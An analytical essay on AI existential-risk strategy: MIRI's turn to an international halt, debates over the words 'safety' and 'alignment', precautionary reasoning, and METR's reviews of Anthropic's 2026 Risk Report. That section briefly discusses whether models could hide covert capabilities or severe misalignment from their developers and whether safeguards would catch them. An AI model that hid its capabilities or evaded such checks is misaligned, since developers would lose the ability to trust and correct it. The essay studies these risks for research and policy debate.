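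Greg Colbourn thought a pivotal act was close to impossible, about as hard as fully aligning an AGI. He pictured an overconfident team launching an AGI before it was ready because another team was about to launch a worse one. He also pictured a rival switching on its own half-aligned system when it saw its GPUs starting to melt. He said global governance had a better chance, even though it might look insurmountable.

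### MIRI turns to an international halt

Within about a year, MIRI was campaigning for something close to what Bensinger had called impossible. Bourgon wrote in a strategy update that in 2023 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim became an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from careless people. If governments wouldn't go that far, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt a dangerous project or the whole field later.

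Bourgon wrote that such an agreement was so obviously difficult that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in solutions that relied on aligned AI. That hope had since shrunk, while the public and policymakers had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. One staff member disagreed in the same document, arguing that MIRI would contribute more in the longer run through technical research.

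Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book calls for a worldwide halt, with international monitoring of the chips that can train advanced AI. It suggests that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without supervision. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop people publishing research on more efficient ways to build AI, which addresses Bensinger's worry that better methods will eventually make AGI possible on a home computer. MIRI still favoured an international halt in 2026.

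The new position contradicts *AGI Ruin* less than it appears to. Yudkowsky warned there that restraint only delays disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely everywhere. In the book, he and Soares call for roughly that kind of stop. They had changed their estimate of whether anyone could bring it about, or at least of how it compared with the alternatives.

Soares and MIRI still hold most of the 2022 essay's other premises, including that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, that the acute risk period has to end, and that humanity should build superintelligence one day. They no longer assume that an AGI must end the acute risk period. They have also become more pessimistic about people's ability to solve alignment. In the essay, Soares hoped that a slowdown would give researchers time to solve it, but by the time of the strategy update, he and Yudkowsky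 thought people should not attempt it at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds first, perhaps by uploading them, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted.

This greatly weakens the complaint about safe but useless AI. If a treaty stops the next developer, an AI does not have to, and one that is harmless because it is weak becomes the kind governments should permit. If the treaty fails or never comes, Yudkowsky's argument still applies. The halt is also closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a pivotal act, and it raises the questions Yudkowsky asked Critch about monitoring and force. Yudkowsky answered the question about force in *TIME* in March 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

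### Low risk from limited models

No treaty exists, and companies now have to judge the safety of systems they are already using. *Risk Report* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses several possible reasons for confidence separately. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if it had. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

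The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

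Soares draws the same distinction when he says that a developer who meets his threshold has probably just kept the AGI weak. A low risk estimate can mean that a system would behave well with great power, or only that it lacks such power. Jurkovic and colleagues found better evidence for the second explanation, which holds only until the models improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

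This margin appears to be narrowing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private information, METR examined the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

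However, METR's reviewers asked whether models already in use might cause a catastrophe, while Soares asks whether anyone could trust an AGI with the power to end the acute risk period. People rely on the Claude models every day, so the models are useless only in his special sense. And a low risk from one company's current models, whatever the reason, does not lower the risk from what another company may build next year.

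## Is "safety" the wrong name for the goal?

Soares objects to the word "safety" for three reasons. It names one part of the problem as if that were the whole, it lets people count a harmless but useless system as a success, and many people who use it refuse to take any risk.

The first complaint is fair, but it also applies to "alignment", the word Soares prefers. An aligned AGI could still cause a disaster, for instance if its makers asked it to build a successor and it got the successor's goals wrong. In the EA Forum thread, Rob Bensinger listed what developers would need to do to use an early AGI to stop AGI from spreading. They would have to choose a suitable task, make the AGI capable enough to do it, align the AGI so that it did the task without catastrophic side effects, and afterwards hand control to some reasonable decision-making process. Alignment is one item on that list, so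 calling the whole project "alignment" also names it after only one of its parts.

The commenter ThomasW doubted that many people make the mistake of thinking useless systems would be enough. ThomasW wrote that people, including AI researchers, tend to hear what they want to hear, and that this mistake did not seem to be the biggest misreading in 2022. Soares said he kept having to correct people, but neither side offered evidence beyond personal experience.

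### The proxy and the real goal

Soares regards safety as a proxy that people aim at because it usually leads to what they really want. He wants a near-optimal long-run future, and he thinks humanity will need superintelligence to reach it because using the universe's resources well will take so much good thinking. Bensinger put the point more strongly in December 2022 in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, which he wrote largely from Soares's notes. He wrote that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would lose nearly all of the future's value, and that they wanted it as soon as people could be confident of a good outcome.

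This argument is incomplete. Even if the future depends on a great deal of good thinking, machines might not have to do all of it. Some could be done by enhanced or uploaded humans, to whom MIRI later hoped to leave the alignment problem. The estimate that humanity would lose "nearly all" of the value also assumes that a civilisation spread across the universe would be enormously better than a good one that stayed on Earth. Someone who rejects that assumption can still agree with Soares about the danger of extinction.

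Aleksi Maunu asked in the thread when the proxy and the real goal would conflict. He thought a good future would become much easier to reach if people could be reasonably sure of preventing harm from the AI systems they expected to see. He added that people with very different moral views can agree on safety, and could settle their disagreements about what a great future is later, when the danger is lower. He gave one example of a conflict himself, permanent surveillance that stops anyone from developing advanced AI. Another commenter, Linch, suggested economic stagnation, which would also prevent an AI catastrophe but be very bad in the long run.

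In both examples, people avoid the catastrophe by never building AGI. MIRI now faces a version of this conflict, because in *The Problem* it describes human extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development. Governments would have to monitor a halt, and they might never lift it. A permanent halt would achieve safety but, by MIRI's own estimate, lose most of what it was meant to protect.

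How much the distinction matters in practice depends on how likely survival is. An essay from the research organisation Forethought separates "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity does survive. Its author puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10% of the value of the best feasible future. With round figures of 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible. Making survival certain would raise this only to 10%, while doubling Flourishing would raise it to 16%.

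The figures Soares gave in his comments on Carlsmith imply a survival chance of about 23%. With Flourishing still at 10%, the expected value is 2.3%. Doubling Flourishing would raise it to 4.6%, but making survival certain would raise it to 10%. Someone as pessimistic as Soares therefore has less practical reason than most to insist on the difference between survival, the proxy, and the actual goal, because for now most of the possible gains come from making survival more likely.

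### Would another name be better?

ThomasW thought the term "alignment" was already broken, and gave the example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. OpenAI presented this as alignment work. ThomasW allowed that it might be, but did not think it reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe.

ThomasW thought "good outcomes" was an even worse name. Effective altruists would probably understand that Soares meant near-optimal long-term outcomes, but other AI researchers would interpret the phrase however they liked. Some would take it as encouragement to race towards a technological utopia, and others would think of image classifiers that make racist mistakes. Everyone wants AI to have good outcomes, and researchers already work on making it more capable without needing persuasion, but preventing catastrophe needs advocates.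 The word "safety" may make people think of self-driving cars that crash, but at least they are thinking about AI that causes harm its makers didn't intend. ThomasW argued that it is then easier to explain an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of the same thing.

This is a good argument about how to address the public. It is weaker for researchers, who may also adopt the methods of car safety. Car engineers learn from crashes, but Soares thinks some mistakes with AGI will leave nobody to learn from them.

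Greg Colbourn proposed "AGI x-safety" (short for "existential safety") to exclude car crashes and isolated accidents with robots. Bensinger objected that many people take "existential risk" to mean only extinction, when it also covers anything that would make the future far worse than it could have been. He said adding "safety" might reinforce the mistake by suggesting that the goal is just to prevent bad things. He still preferred "existential safety" to plain "safety", and a week later he said he was fine with "AGI existential safety" until somebody found a better term. He wanted to keep "AI alignment" for the technical side, although other researchers had used the term differently, such as Stuart Russell with "value alignment" and Paul Christiano with "intent alignment". Colbourn finally suggested talking more about "doom", which covers extinction, a permanently stunted future and fates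 worse than extinction.

On LessWrong, one commenter called "AGI safety" plausibly the least bad option and used it only for making AGIs that don't kill everyone. The commenter called the larger project "safe and beneficial AGI" or, more casually, "awesome post-AGI utopia". Using separate names for the two goals addresses the complaint that "safety" describes only part of the goal better than any single name could. But someone could still work on the easier goal and claim credit for the harder one.

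### Does "safety" mean refusing every risk?

Another LessWrong commenter thought that "safe AI" implies zero risk but "AI safety" doesn't, just as "aircraft safety" doesn't. The aircraft comparison also answers the complaint about useless systems, since no engineer would consider an airliner that can't take off a success.

The comparison is less helpful to Soares's own definition. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), about one modern commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident. A 50% chance of disaster is eight million times higher. People who work on aircraft accept some risk, but they would not call Soares's threshold safe. The same essay notes that the aviation industry took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold, and that AI developers won't have that long.

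Soares's complaint that the precautionary principle rules out risks even when the benefits "clearly dominate" fits only its strongest versions. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), probably the best-known version, is much milder. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle doesn't forbid risky activities, and the words "cost-effective" require governments to consider costs.

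Principle 15 concerns the environment, but lawyers have applied the idea to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI's threat to humanity's existence could in theory require precautionary regulation because scientists still disagree about it, and criticises opponents of regulation for using that disagreement as a reason to do nothing. Soares has little reason to object, since he also wants people to act before anyone has proved the danger.

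In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) state the principle more strongly, as urging "positive proof of safety" before anyone deploys a new technology, and say that AI companies should bear the burden of proof. Soares rejects proof as a standard but agrees with them about the burden, because his definition requires good reason to believe that an AGI won't kill everyone, and only its developers could supply that.

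Philosophers used to be as dismissive of the precautionary principle as Soares is. The debate began with "skepticism and scorn" (Munthe 2020, *Precautionary Principle*) but soon moved on. The main objection is that weak versions of the principle are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions contradict themselves. Precautions carry risks of their own, so a strong principle forbids the measures it recommends.

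Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, defends a limited version of the principle meant to escape this dilemma. In his version, uncertainty must not justify inaction against a serious threat, and the response must be proportionate to the threat's severity and plausibility. Steel makes proportionality precise with two tests. "Consistency" requires that the rule used to justify a precaution not also condemn it. "Efficiency" requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

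Suppose we apply the consistency test to the rule that people should stop any activity that might make humanity lose nearly all of its future's value. The rule forbids building AGI now. If MIRI's leaders are right about what humanity would lose without AGI, it also forbids a permanent ban. It allows a temporary pause if the chance of the pause becoming permanent is too small to trigger the rule. This is close to Soares's position. Bensinger explained in December 2022 that he wrote "pause" instead of "never build AGI at all" for this reason.

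According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle agree that precaution is warranted only against realistic threats. Critics who regard an AI takeover as science fiction can therefore accept the principle and still oppose a pause.

### Is Soares's case for a pause precautionary?

Soares would pause work on capabilities until people had a plan that would probably succeed, if he had magical control of the world's machine-learning research. He grants that more capable systems would teach researchers some new things about alignment. But researchers already have plenty of systems to study and understand them poorly, and he thinks the field is mainly short of work that must be done in sequence, which takes time no matter how many people join in. He also thinks any company can help by slowing down alone, since that gives everyone else more time.

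Soares is weighing costs against benefits here, and given his odds, he doesn't need a special rule about uncertainty. A theory from Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, shows who might need one. Buchak argues that reasonable people may give good outcomes less weight than their probabilities, for example by squaring the probability of the best outcome. Suppose, with invented values, that a very good future is worth 100 and a catastrophe 0, and that waiting guarantees the good future but costs 8 points in delay:

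| | Chance of success if built now | Ordinary expected value | Cautious value (probability squared) | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 5% risk | 95% | 95 | about 90 | 92 |
| Soares's 77% risk | 23% | 23 | about 5 | 92 |

At Soares's odds, both methods favour waiting by a wide margin. At Carlsmith's, the ordinary calculation favours building now and the cautious one favours waiting. So only people who think the risk is fairly small need some form of precaution to justify a pause, and Soares would have more allies for a pause if he didn't call the precautionary principle nonsense. Waiting doesn't actually guarantee anything, which weakens the case for it at both sets of odds.

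Luke Chambers raised a different problem with Soares's remark about benefits that "clearly dominate". He wrote that the people who bear the risks are very rarely the people who gain, and that a coal miner with damaged lungs would weigh the value of coal differently from the mine's owner. The example fits many present uses of AI better than it fits extinction, which would kill the owner as well. Even then, the owners of an AI company would collect an unusually large share of the gains if all went well, and everyone else would have had no say. Under Buchak's theory, people who choose on behalf of others without knowing how those others feel about risk should give bad outcomes as much weight as the most risk-averse reasonable person would. A developer who is willing to gamble with his own life would therefore have to be more careful when other people's lives are also at risk.

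### "Safety" and "alignment" since 2025

Two governments have since dropped the word "safety", though not for Soares's reasons. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), a minister told Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves", although "security" usually suggests protection from hostile people.

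In June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations". The statement directs the centre's evaluations towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Nobody can demonstrate in advance that an AGI will take over the world, so the new name and remit are further from Soares's concern than the old ones.

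The meaning of "alignment" has continued to drift, as Soares expected. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described alignment as making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. That is much closer to what Soares calls safety than to a future that goes as well as it could. Companies also use the word for part of their products' ordinary training. METR's reviewers, for example, discussed the alignment training Anthropic had already given its models without treating it as proof that the models were aligned.
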